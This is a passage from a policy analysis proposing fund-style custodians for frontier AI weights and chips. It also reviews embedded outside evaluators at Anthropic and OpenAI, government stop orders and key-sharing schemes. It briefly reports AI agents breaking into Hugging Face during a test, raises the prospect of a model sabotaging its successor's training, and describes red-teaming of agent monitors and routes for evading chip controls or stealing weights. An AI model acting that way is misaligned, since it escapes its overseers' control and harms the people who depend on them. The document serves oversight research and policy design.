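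Of the proposals, this one is closest to a depositary's power to stop a deal, and the licensing body would not have to own any chips. The paper suggests that a national regulator or a treaty organisation issue the licences. An independent custodian could also issue them under a regulator's rules. The custodian would have to judge whether the developer had met the conditions for renewal, since the count of operations would not show what the model could do.

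Intel has sold a product that works similarly, letting owners of some of its processors unlock extra features after purchase. This shows that a manufacturer can control features remotely, but Intel's customers want the features and have little reason to attack the system. A developer that had spent billions of dollars on chips would have a much stronger reason to forge a licence. The paper acknowledges that a software-only version would have low resistance to tampering. As of late 2026, no AI chip with a compute limit set by an outside regulator appears to be on sale.

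| Proposal | Who holds the chips | Who sees the workload | Who can stop it | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers as inspectors | The provider or its financing companies | The provider sees its size and general type | The provider | Usage records and the ability to cut off customers |
| Registry and audits | The existing owners | Nobody outside, though some checks could show whether a chip is busy | Governments, slowly, by blocking new purchases | Manufacturers' own records |
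| Caps and licences | The existing owners | The chip counts operations but does not report their purpose | The body that issues the licences | Commercial licensing of processor features |

### Chips outside the scheme

All three proposals depend on covering enough of the world's chips. A developer could evade the controls by smuggling chips, continuing to use older ones, or moving to a country with weaker rules. Belfield replies that smuggling already happens under American export controls, but that most assessments, as of 2024, found it fairly small. Countries that had accepted the rules would not want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that undercut them. Old chips would also become less useful every year.

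This is a reasonable answer for the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of recent chips in working order. It is much weaker for running an existing model. If a company hid 64 of its 100,000 registered chips, enough to run a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, an inspector who checked 60 entries would have less than a 4% chance of finding one missing. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 4,600 checks. A thief with a frontier model's weights might therefore be able to run it on chips that an audit would be unlikely to notice were missing.

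Training may become easier to spread out as well. One proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would limit how many chips can work together, or how fast they can exchange data. According to the paper, this approach is already becoming less effective, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual data capacity between groups and achieved similar results. Two medium-sized data centres could then do the work of a large one while each looked harmless. Using the receipts to count total computation would be a better defence than limiting cluster size.

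Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given level of ability, so any fixed limit becomes looser over time. The paper suggests that regulators lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation. But each reduction would bring more companies and chips into the scheme, including chips sold before anyone thought they needed a licence.

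## Outside monitoring without custody at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. These embedded assessors, as OpenAI calls them, can examine unreleased models and internal records, but they hold no weights, keys or chips. Their work resembles a depositary's oversight, but they do no safekeeping and lack the statutory backing that obliges a fund manager to accept that oversight.

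### Why evaluators moved inside

Outside testers used to see a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the repository for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test. The problem arose long before the model was finished, so a pre-release test could not have caught it. A model could also do harm inside the company before outsiders had access, such as by tampering with the training of its successor.

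The testers also had little freedom to publish. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved their publications in advance. Its contracts treated results from unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and no payment depended on what they found.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same kind of access soon afterwards.

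### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese editor Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

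METR publishes its own risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the conclusions. This is a real improvement on the terms METR had agreed to earlier for a review it published five days after the announcement. Anthropic neither blocked that review nor cut any passage from it, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it could have done either.

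Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators cannot hold its shares or depend on it financially. METR seems able to meet the second condition, since its *Updates* page records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff, some of them were too close socially to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR has disclosed the social ties, and also that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

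Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced the details, and the lack of a veto answers part of the complaint. The point about revocation still looks right, because no law appears to require Anthropic to keep METR's team, whereas an OEIC cannot operate without a depositary and needs the FCA's approval to replace one. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could complain publicly but probably could not regain access.

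Even an assessor that holds no weights can be a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An attacker who compromised an assessor with wide access to a developer's systems might do much more damage.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four organisations, each with a separate and fairly narrow job.

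| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Its findings, subject to redactions |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |
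| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Findings as the work proceeds, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the team will start with selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved partway through training. It will also see relevant training data, test results and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, and has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again later.

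Goodfire's role is the least like a depositary's. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI. According to reports, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. Its work could well make models safer, but the public will learn less from it than from an assessment written for outsiders.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the clearest terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on a handful of models, at least one for internal use only, starting in early December. Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and many records of earlier tests. They can ask to see more, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it. They will report publicly on what they asked for and what OpenAI refused.

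Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI also approves each member of the team, after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full report, but the public version will leave out everything about internal-only models, which may be the most capable and the least tested.

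Apollo is further restricted in publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer told Apollo that a colleague had switched off a safety monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent evidence, such as a gap in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the deal.

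Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement would discourage whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

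These terms fall short of what Altman promised, and Transluce denies that its access is "employee-like". The terms still go further than OpenAI's 2025 terms. For example, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

The pilots also expire by default. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. No assessor at either company appears to have the power to stop a training run or a release.

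### What METR found at Anthropic

The OpenAI pilots are too new to have produced much, but METR had been reviewing Anthropic's work for about a year before its staff moved in. Its early reviews show that an outsider can add something even when it agrees with the company.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with overly broad questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research. METR would have missed the survey's faults if it had checked only that Anthropic had run a survey and written a report, as Northern Trust mostly did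 with Link's stress tests.

METR has also tested safeguards directly. In March 2026, one of its staff finished a three-week attempt to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, in which someone from Redwood Research took part, also found new weaknesses. METR published it in October.

METR's most important finding, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research, though with substantial uncertainty.

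Anthropic's public account in August had been more reassuring. It acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

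METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. At that pace, Anthropic would need about 185 days to make what used to be a year's progress, compared with 182.5 days at exactly twice the old pace. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" was true of this indicator but gave readers the wrong impression.

METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated that threshold since its previous report, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026). An outsider who could read only the public version would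 have had little chance of spotting the problem.

### What followed

The threshold, as METR's Ajeya Cotra explains it, has two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already crossed it. (Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.)

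In the same week, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have hastened this announcement, but Anthropic had the same data and a legal duty to warn investors about risks, so it might have done so anyway.

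Outsiders cannot check METR's main finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Outsiders have to assume a lot to interpret the finding, as Cotra's attempt shows. Models improve through better methods as well as more computing power. If better methods alone caused the doubling, Cotra reasons, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of researchers' work, so researchers would have to be getting four to nine times as much done.

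Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelve. This agreement is weak support, since METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May partly because people answer such questions unreliably. The redacted evidence might show the true figure is much lower or higher.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, which the public had not received either. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. White also mentioned voluntary steps towards new safety principles but announced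 no pause in the research.

A fund depositary that finds a significant problem must tell the FCA, which can demand the evidence and order a remedy. METR could publish its conclusion, and Anthropic could then decide how to respond. Transluce will be able to take its full findings to a committee, but that committee belongs to the foundation connected with the company under assessment.

### A trust that can choose directors

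Anthropic also has an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over the company but does not control its models or hold their weights. In 2023, Anthropic described the Trust as a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, and under the original plan it would eventually elect a majority of the board.

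A trust that elects most of a company's board has, in one respect, more power than an OEIC's depositary. The trust could elect directors who would replace the chief executive over a safety dispute, while the depositary can dismiss a fund's sole director on few grounds other than insolvency.

However, the Trust's power is slow and indirect. If the trustees learned on a Monday that Anthropic would release a dangerous model on Friday, they could pressure the directors but could not withhold a key, and assembling a new board might take weeks. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, whereas an OEIC's shareholders cannot vote to remove the requirement to have a depositary.

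The trustees would also need good information. They may ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but they had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed it anyway. The two arrangements could complement each other because, of the two, only METR can find a problem and only the Trust can replace a director. For this to work, the trustees would need to receive METR's unredacted findings promptly and be willing to act on them.

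### A stop ordered by a government

In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to disable two of its models, which stayed off until 1 July. The department did this through its legal authority over an American company, without owning the models, holding their decryption keys or controlling the chips.

This is the best evidence that a custodian is unnecessary. A large company is unlikely to defy its own government openly, and its engineers can switch off a model faster than an outsider could. The FCA can likewise stop an OEIC's dealings without holding any of its assets.

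An order of this kind works only while the developer obeys it and controls every copy of the weights. It would not stop anyone from using stolen weights, and the government would have trouble confirming that the developer had stopped using a model internally. Embedded assessors could help confirm this if they had access to the right systems and could report to the government.

A government can also misuse such a power. Officials might disable a model over a trade dispute, or leave a dangerous one running because the military wanted it. An independent custodian with narrow legal duties might be more predictable, but a government that could order the developer to act could probably order the custodian to as well.

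### Making outside checks compulsory

In the September essay, Amodei asked every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators. In a sequel at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed requiring this by law, along with risk assessments and outside testing. The government would be able to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In a letter, White calls this a speed limit that would keep people involved in AI development.

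The waiting period would give assessors limited time to work. Transluce's six-week pilot would fit into 60 days, but Apollo's four-month pilot would take longer than 90. Assessors would have to be in place, with their access agreed, before the period began, which is a good argument for continuing access rather than a series of short pilots.

The power to block training matters more, because it would give somebody the authority to act on what the assessors found. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules for its own benefit. His suspicion is reasonable, because large developers can afford compliance costs that might put a smaller rival out of business. But it mainly concerns which companies the law covers and who writes the tests, and a law that applied only to the few developers training the strongest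 models would largely avoid the problem.

Bank examiners, on whom Amodei modelled the idea, work for public authorities. A bank cannot choose them, dismiss them or redact their reports to the authority, which can order the bank to stop unsafe practices. METR's staff at Anthropic work on site with some of the same access, but have none of these protections or powers. Even with them, bank supervision can fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not pushed hard enough for the bank to fix them.

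Governments may also struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments decide what results they want and license private firms to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these firms and follow its requirements. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking developers, and could pay higher salaries than a government department.

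### The risk of lenient verifiers

If developers can choose their verifier, they may choose the most lenient. Suppose three verifiers are licensed. Two would spend two months testing a model and might fail it, while the third would spend a week and has never failed anyone. A developer racing its rivals would be tempted to hire the third, and the other two would lose business until they relaxed their standards. An ACD choosing a depositary or a company choosing its auditor may face the same temptation.

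Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise the verifiers and revoke the licences of those that fail to meet its goals. This should work where failures are frequent enough to measure. If the main concern is a rare catastrophe, a careless verifier could keep a perfect record for years. The government would have to repeat some of the verifier's tests to judge the quality of its work.

Another answer is to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other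 inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories cut their pollution.

This is strong evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. Random assignment would be harder to apply to AI because there are few qualified assessors. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a random draw might often send a developer the same people it would have chosen. Central payment would still help because assessors would not have to fear losing a client.

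Checking an assessor's conclusions would also be harder. In Gujarat, a second inspector could put another probe in the same chimney and compare the readings. An AI assessor could rerun a developer's tests, but two competent assessors could get the same results and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release.

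## A depositary for a frontier developer, tested on five situations

No country licenses a body to hold AI models and chips, so the regime described next is hypothetical. It follows the OEIC rules where they fit and takes the rest from the proposals for custody of weights and chips.

Suppose Parliament requires every frontier developer to have a licensed depositary with separate owners and staff. One developer has 100,000 AI chips and a model that cost £500 million to train. Its depositary has five jobs:

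- It holds legal title to the chips through a nominee company, and the developer needs its consent to sell or move them.
- It holds some of the shares of the key that decrypts the model's weights.
- It keeps a register of every authorised copy, with the file's fingerprint, location and purpose.
- It takes reasonable care to check that the developer stays within written limits, such as a cap on the computation used in a training run.
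- It reports significant problems to a regulator.

The developer must immediately answer the depositary's reasonable requests for information. It must also keep records showing that it followed the rules for six years, as the FCA requires of fund managers. If the developer breaks a limit, the depositary can make it restore the previous situation at its own cost. Under the statute, the depositary owes its duty to the public, and the developer keeps the safety duties of an operator. The depositary is therefore not liable, as a building owner can be, for what it does not control.

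The regime also assumes that chips encrypt the weights during training and that machines get the key only after proving which software they are running. Equipment that checks the software before releasing the key is already on sale, but encrypting the weights during training still needs years of research.

### Five shares of a key, with three needed

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key into pieces so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. The version that needs three pieces works because three points determine a parabola.

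Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks a random curve that starts at 7, such as 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*², and gives out its heights at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Anyone with three of the heights can work out the curve and where it starts. From the first three, the sum is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Someone with only two heights can draw a parabola through them from any starting point, so they have learned nothing useful. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes every possible key exactly equally likely.)

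In the imaginary regime, the developer gets two shares of the key, the depositary two and the regulator one. The alternative is a key that needs both the developer and the depositary, with no share for the regulator.

| Who cooperates | Any three of five shares | Developer and depositary must both sign |
|---|---|---|
| Any one party alone | Locked | Locked |
| Developer and depositary | Unlocked | Unlocked |
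| Developer and regulator | Unlocked | Locked |
| Depositary and regulator | Unlocked | Locked |

If unlocking the model takes three of the five shares, any two parties can do it together, so the regulator's one share gives it as much power as each of the others has with two. The developer and the regulator can bypass the depositary, which would matter if ministers wanted to use a model that the depositary thought was unsafe. The depositary and the regulator can act without the developer, which would be useful if the developer had collapsed, but a healthy company would be alarmed that two outsiders could run its most valuable asset against its will.

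Losing a share changes which parties can act together. If the developer lost one of its two shares, it and the regulator would have only two between them, so the developer would always need the depositary. The depositary could still act with either of the others. The key can be recovered after the loss of any two shares, as long as everyone with a remaining share cooperates.

Requiring both signatures prevents every bypass, but it lets either party block everything. Shamir warned that such vetoes can "paralyze the activities of the group". They also make a simple accident much more serious. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void a 2025 election because it needed keys from all three trustees to decrypt the result and one had lost his. The association decided to rerun the election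 and require only two of the three keys, which meant that two trustees could now collude.

If each share has an independent 1% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of locking everyone out is about 2% with the two-signature scheme and about one in 100,000 with three of five. A compromise is to keep the two signatures but divide each party's half among three of its own offices, any two of which can rebuild it, which makes the chance of a lockout about one in 1,700. In practice the losses wouldn't be independent, because one fire or one bad procedure could destroy several shares in the same organisation.

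Both schemes are vulnerable when the shares are combined, because the whole key then briefly exists in one place. Shamir imagined a device that would make a temporary copy of the key and then destroy it. If the developer's own computer combined the shares, the developer could keep the key and would never need the other parties again. The shares therefore have to be combined in sealed hardware, or each holder has to do part of the decryption with its own share, so that nobody rebuilds the key. Standards for the second method are at an early stage. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, asked for submissions in January and planned 24 preview talks for September and October.

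Britain's closest rules on divided keys are about cryptocurrency. The FCA published them in June 2026, and they start to apply in October 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PS26/11* (2026). They cover a firm that controls a client's assets, meaning it can transfer their benefit to someone else, either alone or through an arrangement it runs. The FCA worked through nine ways of sharing keys. A firm that only looks after a piece of a key too small to complete a transaction is generally outside the custody rules.

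On the same test, an AI depositary with two of five shares might not count as a custodian, even though the public would rely on it. An AI statute would have to define the depositary by its function instead.

### The developer becomes insolvent

Separate title protects a fund's investors because the ACD never owned the fund's assets. In the imaginary regime, the nominee holds the chips for the developer, the company that has failed. The developer's creditors can still claim the chips, so the nominee's title would slow a sale but probably not prevent it.

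The key shares are more useful here. Unlocking the model takes three of the five shares, so the liquidator cannot do it with the developer's two, and neither can anyone who buys them. The depositary and the regulator can refuse to help a buyer with poor security. Together they can also unlock the model themselves and keep it running for hospitals that depend on it. If unlocking also required the developer's signature, they would have to persuade the liquidator.

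Somebody would have to pay for this. Electricity for 2,000 chips might cost £400,000 a month, assuming each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts and the price is 20p per kilowatt-hour. The engineers would probably cost more, and many would be looking for other jobs.

Holding the weights on trust would not prevent a dangerous sale after the developer's collapse. The FCA requires cryptocurrency custodians to hold clients' assets on trust, partly so that a court starts from a clear position on who owns them if the custodian becomes insolvent. An equivalent rule for AI might protect the developer in the same way if its depositary failed, though English law may not treat weights as property that anyone can hold on trust.

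Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* describes escrow that customers can already buy for AI models, but releasing a model from escrow puts another copy into circulation. In the imaginary regime, customers would keep access to the running model but would never receive the model file.

The most useful change would be a statute that let the liquidator sell the model only to another licensed developer with its own depositary. The developer should also set aside several months of running costs while it is solvent. Lenders would need to know about both rules before lending against the chips, because the rules would reduce how much they could recover.

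### A clear breach of a written limit

Suppose the limit for a training run is 10²⁶ operations. The developer runs 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of full speed. It reaches the limit near the end of day 58 and keeps going. On day 60, the depositary's meters show that the run is about 4% over the limit.

This is the situation the regime handles best. Developers save versions of a model as it trains, so the depositary can require this developer to delete everything it saved after passing the limit and return to the version from day 57. Every saved version is encrypted and on the register, so the depositary can also refuse to unlock the later ones. The remedy is very close to making an ACD sell an over-limit shareholding. The engineers keep what they learned in the extra two days, but that probably matters little.

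If the developer refuses to stop, the depositary can decline to renew the machines' permission to use the key. If any three of five key shares are enough, the regulator could supply the missing share and the run would continue. The depositary can stop the developer on its own only if the key needs both their signatures. Relying on its title to the chips would be slower, because somebody would have to get into the data centre or persuade the landlord to cut the power.

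A depositary might still hesitate to stop a run, because if a faulty meter misled it, it could face a claim for the full cost of the idle chips. At £2 per chip per hour, stopping 50,000 chips costs £2.4 million a day. The statute should protect a depositary that stops a run honestly and on reasonable grounds. It would be better still if the run paused automatically at the limit unless the depositary and the regulator both agreed to extend it, as a property fund now closes by default when its valuer is too uncertain.

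The depositary would also need some discretion over trivial breaches. Under the FCA's rules, an ACD need not normally pay compensation for a pricing error that the depositary considers of minimal significance. The depositary could treat an overrun of a few minutes similarly, as long as it did not happen every week.

### Danger that grows within the limits

Suppose the developer never breaks the limit, but its training methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁶ operations produces a model that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, the regulator would have to cut it to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two.

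A model can also become more dangerous without any further training. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, distinguishes a model from the systems companies build with it, which can have very different risks. If the developer connected an existing model to email, a bank account and tools for running code, the model could do much more harm, but the file's fingerprint would not change and the register would still be accurate.

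Holding title and keys does not help the depositary here, because it has no grounds to withhold anything. Much of the Woodford fund's risk also built up where its 10% limit did not apply. The depositary can demand information, but that helps only if its staff know what to ask for.

The depositary needs a duty to make its own assessment of the danger, like the duty the FCA created for depositaries of illiquid funds. It would choose its own tests and run them on the current model with all the model's tools attached. The secure enclave trial in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* gives some reason to think such testing could work without exposing either side's secrets. Some of the written limits should depend on test results as well as computation, and the developer should have to update the register whenever it gives the model new tools.

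Test results will often be ambiguous. If a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, up from 20% the month before, two careful testers could disagree about what to do. The depositary could reasonably demand an explanation and refer the case to the regulator, but it probably shouldn't be able to shut down the model on its own unless there has been a breach. That makes it slower to act in cases that no rule covers, and it is hard to see how to avoid this without making the depositary the real manager of the company.

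### A copy outside the register

An engineer copies the weights to a portable drive and takes them home. What happens next depends on whether the file is encrypted.

An encrypted copy of the weights is useless without the key. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format that works with common AI software, so a developer would not need to rebuild its systems. But an authorised user can decrypt the weights in an ordinary programming environment, so somebody who controls that user's computer could probably save the decrypted version. The format therefore protects well against theft of a drive but much less well against a dishonest employee with a key.

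If the engineer takes an unencrypted copy, the regime has already failed. Neither the register, which lists only the copies that should exist, nor the tests in *Proof of retention* can reveal the stolen one. The depositary's title to 100,000 chips doesn't prevent the thief from running the model on 64 chips rented elsewhere.

The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people have access to the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that training a large model takes many teams, so many people have access. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. If 200 people each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the model in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%, compared with about 2% for 20 people.

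The depositary could therefore keep a second list, naming everyone who can unlock the weights or see them unencrypted. The FCA's new cryptocurrency rules set a useful precedent by requiring a custodian acting as trustee to record who else could transfer a client's assets, without relying on a third party's records. An AI depositary should likewise get its information from the machines that control access, not from a spreadsheet the developer sends each quarter.

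A more radical change would ensure that a complete copy never exists in one place. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a design for people who pool their computers to train or run a model. Each participant holds one part of the model and passes its results to the next participant. The parts keep changing in a coordinated way, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together but the whole model works as before.

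The design assumes that most participants are honest and that an attacker has far less computing power than the whole group. Neither assumption holds for a developer that owns every machine, since it could collect all the parts of the model at once. The depositary would have to run at least one part on machines the developer could not enter. Every customer's request would then pass through the depositary's computers, and a failure there would stop the service. The depositary would also be much more involved in running the model than a custodian should want to be. A thief with nine of ten parts might be able to retrain the tenth for much less than the cost of the original model.

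### A public release of the weights

Suppose the developer publishes the weights, and three days later the depositary discovers that the model can help people make a biological weapon. Unlike a forbidden share purchase, the release can't be reversed. The depositary can ask the website to remove the file, but thousands of people may already have downloaded it. They can run the model on their own machines, as *OML* (2024) explains, and remove its safeguards.

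Protection has to work before the release, and the three-of-five scheme offers little at that stage. The developer and the regulator could publish the model over the depositary's objection, and the depositary and the regulator could even do so over the developer's.

A public release should require all three parties to agree. The machines could block any program that exports the weights unless each party had signed it with a separate key kept for this purpose. Losing a key would delay the release until the parties replaced it, but a delay is tolerable because a release can't be undone.

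Governments could also require a release in stages. *Policy Approaches*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, lists options including banning wide distribution of certain weights, licensing the firms that receive them and controlling who may perform particular tasks with a model. A developer might offer the model through its own servers for three months, then send the weights to 20 licensed laboratories, and publish them only if nothing alarming turned up. The developer could reverse the release if problems appeared at the first stage, but a recall at the second would depend on all 20 laboratories keeping their promises and keeping the weights secure.

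Some researchers hope to make the released file itself safer. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) explores ways to separate public and private abilities within the same weights, so that only authorised users could recover the private ones. The paper notes that one earlier method depends on the developer controlling how the model runs, so it offers no protection after release. Any such method would have to withstand years of attack by people with a complete copy. Even if the private abilities stayed hidden, someone might train similar ones into the public version. A depositary shouldn't skip its other checks because of this separation.

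### Whether enough firms could do the job

The British fund industry suggests how many depositaries a market can support. According to the FCA, 12 depositaries serve more than 1,000 authorised AIFs with about £780 billion of assets. That averages more than 80 funds and about £65 billion per depositary. The FCA's 2026 proposals are relevant to 45 depositaries, including those that serve other kinds of fund.

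The largest custodians are global banks. PostTrade 360's *New research charts UK fund surge as service‑provider rankings shift* puts the assets of UK regulated funds at $2.89 trillion at the end of 2024 and ranks Northern Trust, State Street and HSBC as the top three custodians. In Luxembourg, the five largest custodian banks hold about 67% of the assets and the top ten hold 83%, according to KPMG's *Depositary banking custodian services survey 2025* (2025).

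If an industry with so many funds supports so few large firms, a handful of frontier developers might support two or three depositaries. An AI depositary with two clients would lose about half its income if one left, so it would have more reason to avoid annoying them than a fund depositary with 80 clients. If one depositary lost its licence, it might be months before the others had enough staff to take over its clients.

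No existing type of firm has all the necessary skills and capital. Banks have capital and know how to keep records of ownership, but few could judge whether a model is dangerous. Evaluators such as METR understand the models but have far less capital than banks. Cryptocurrency custodians have experience with divided keys. An AI specialist could hold the licence, do the checking, and hire a bank to run the nominee company and guard the key shares, much as a UCITS depositary delegates safekeeping.

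### What the depositary could afford to lose

Strict liability would be practical for the chips. Replacing all 100,000 at £30,000 each would cost £3 billion, but a thief is much more likely to take 100, worth £3 million, and an insurer could price that risk. The cost of losing key shares also has a rough upper limit, because at worst the developer would have to train the £500 million model again.

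Harm to strangers from a leaked model has no such limit. Suppose the regime made the depositary liable for up to £5 billion if its own negligence caused a leak, and required it to hold enough capital to pay. If investors wanted a 10% annual return, the capital alone would cost £500 million a year. By comparison, 60 specialists at £300,000 each and £12 million for secure premises and equipment would cost £30 million.

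Reducing the liability cap to £250 million would cut the cost of capital to £25 million a year. A developer spending £10 billion a year on computing could easily pay a fee of £55 million. A low cap therefore seems unavoidable, but after a £5 billion disaster it would leave victims or taxpayers to bear 95% of the loss. Much of the depositary's incentive to be careful would have to come from the fear of losing its licence. A low cap also strengthens the case for having the state, or the developers as a group, cover losses above it.

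### Who appoints, pays and replaces it

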